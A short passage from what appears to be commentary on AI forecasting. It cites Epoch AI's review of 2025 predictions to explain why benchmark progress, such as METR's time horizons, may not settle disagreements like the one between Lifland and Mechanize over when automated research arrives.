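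Further progress on benchmarks won't necessarily settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that people can expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting slow benchmark progress, because they may doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Someone who holds Mechanize's view could accept every time horizon METR has published and still expect automated research to be far off.
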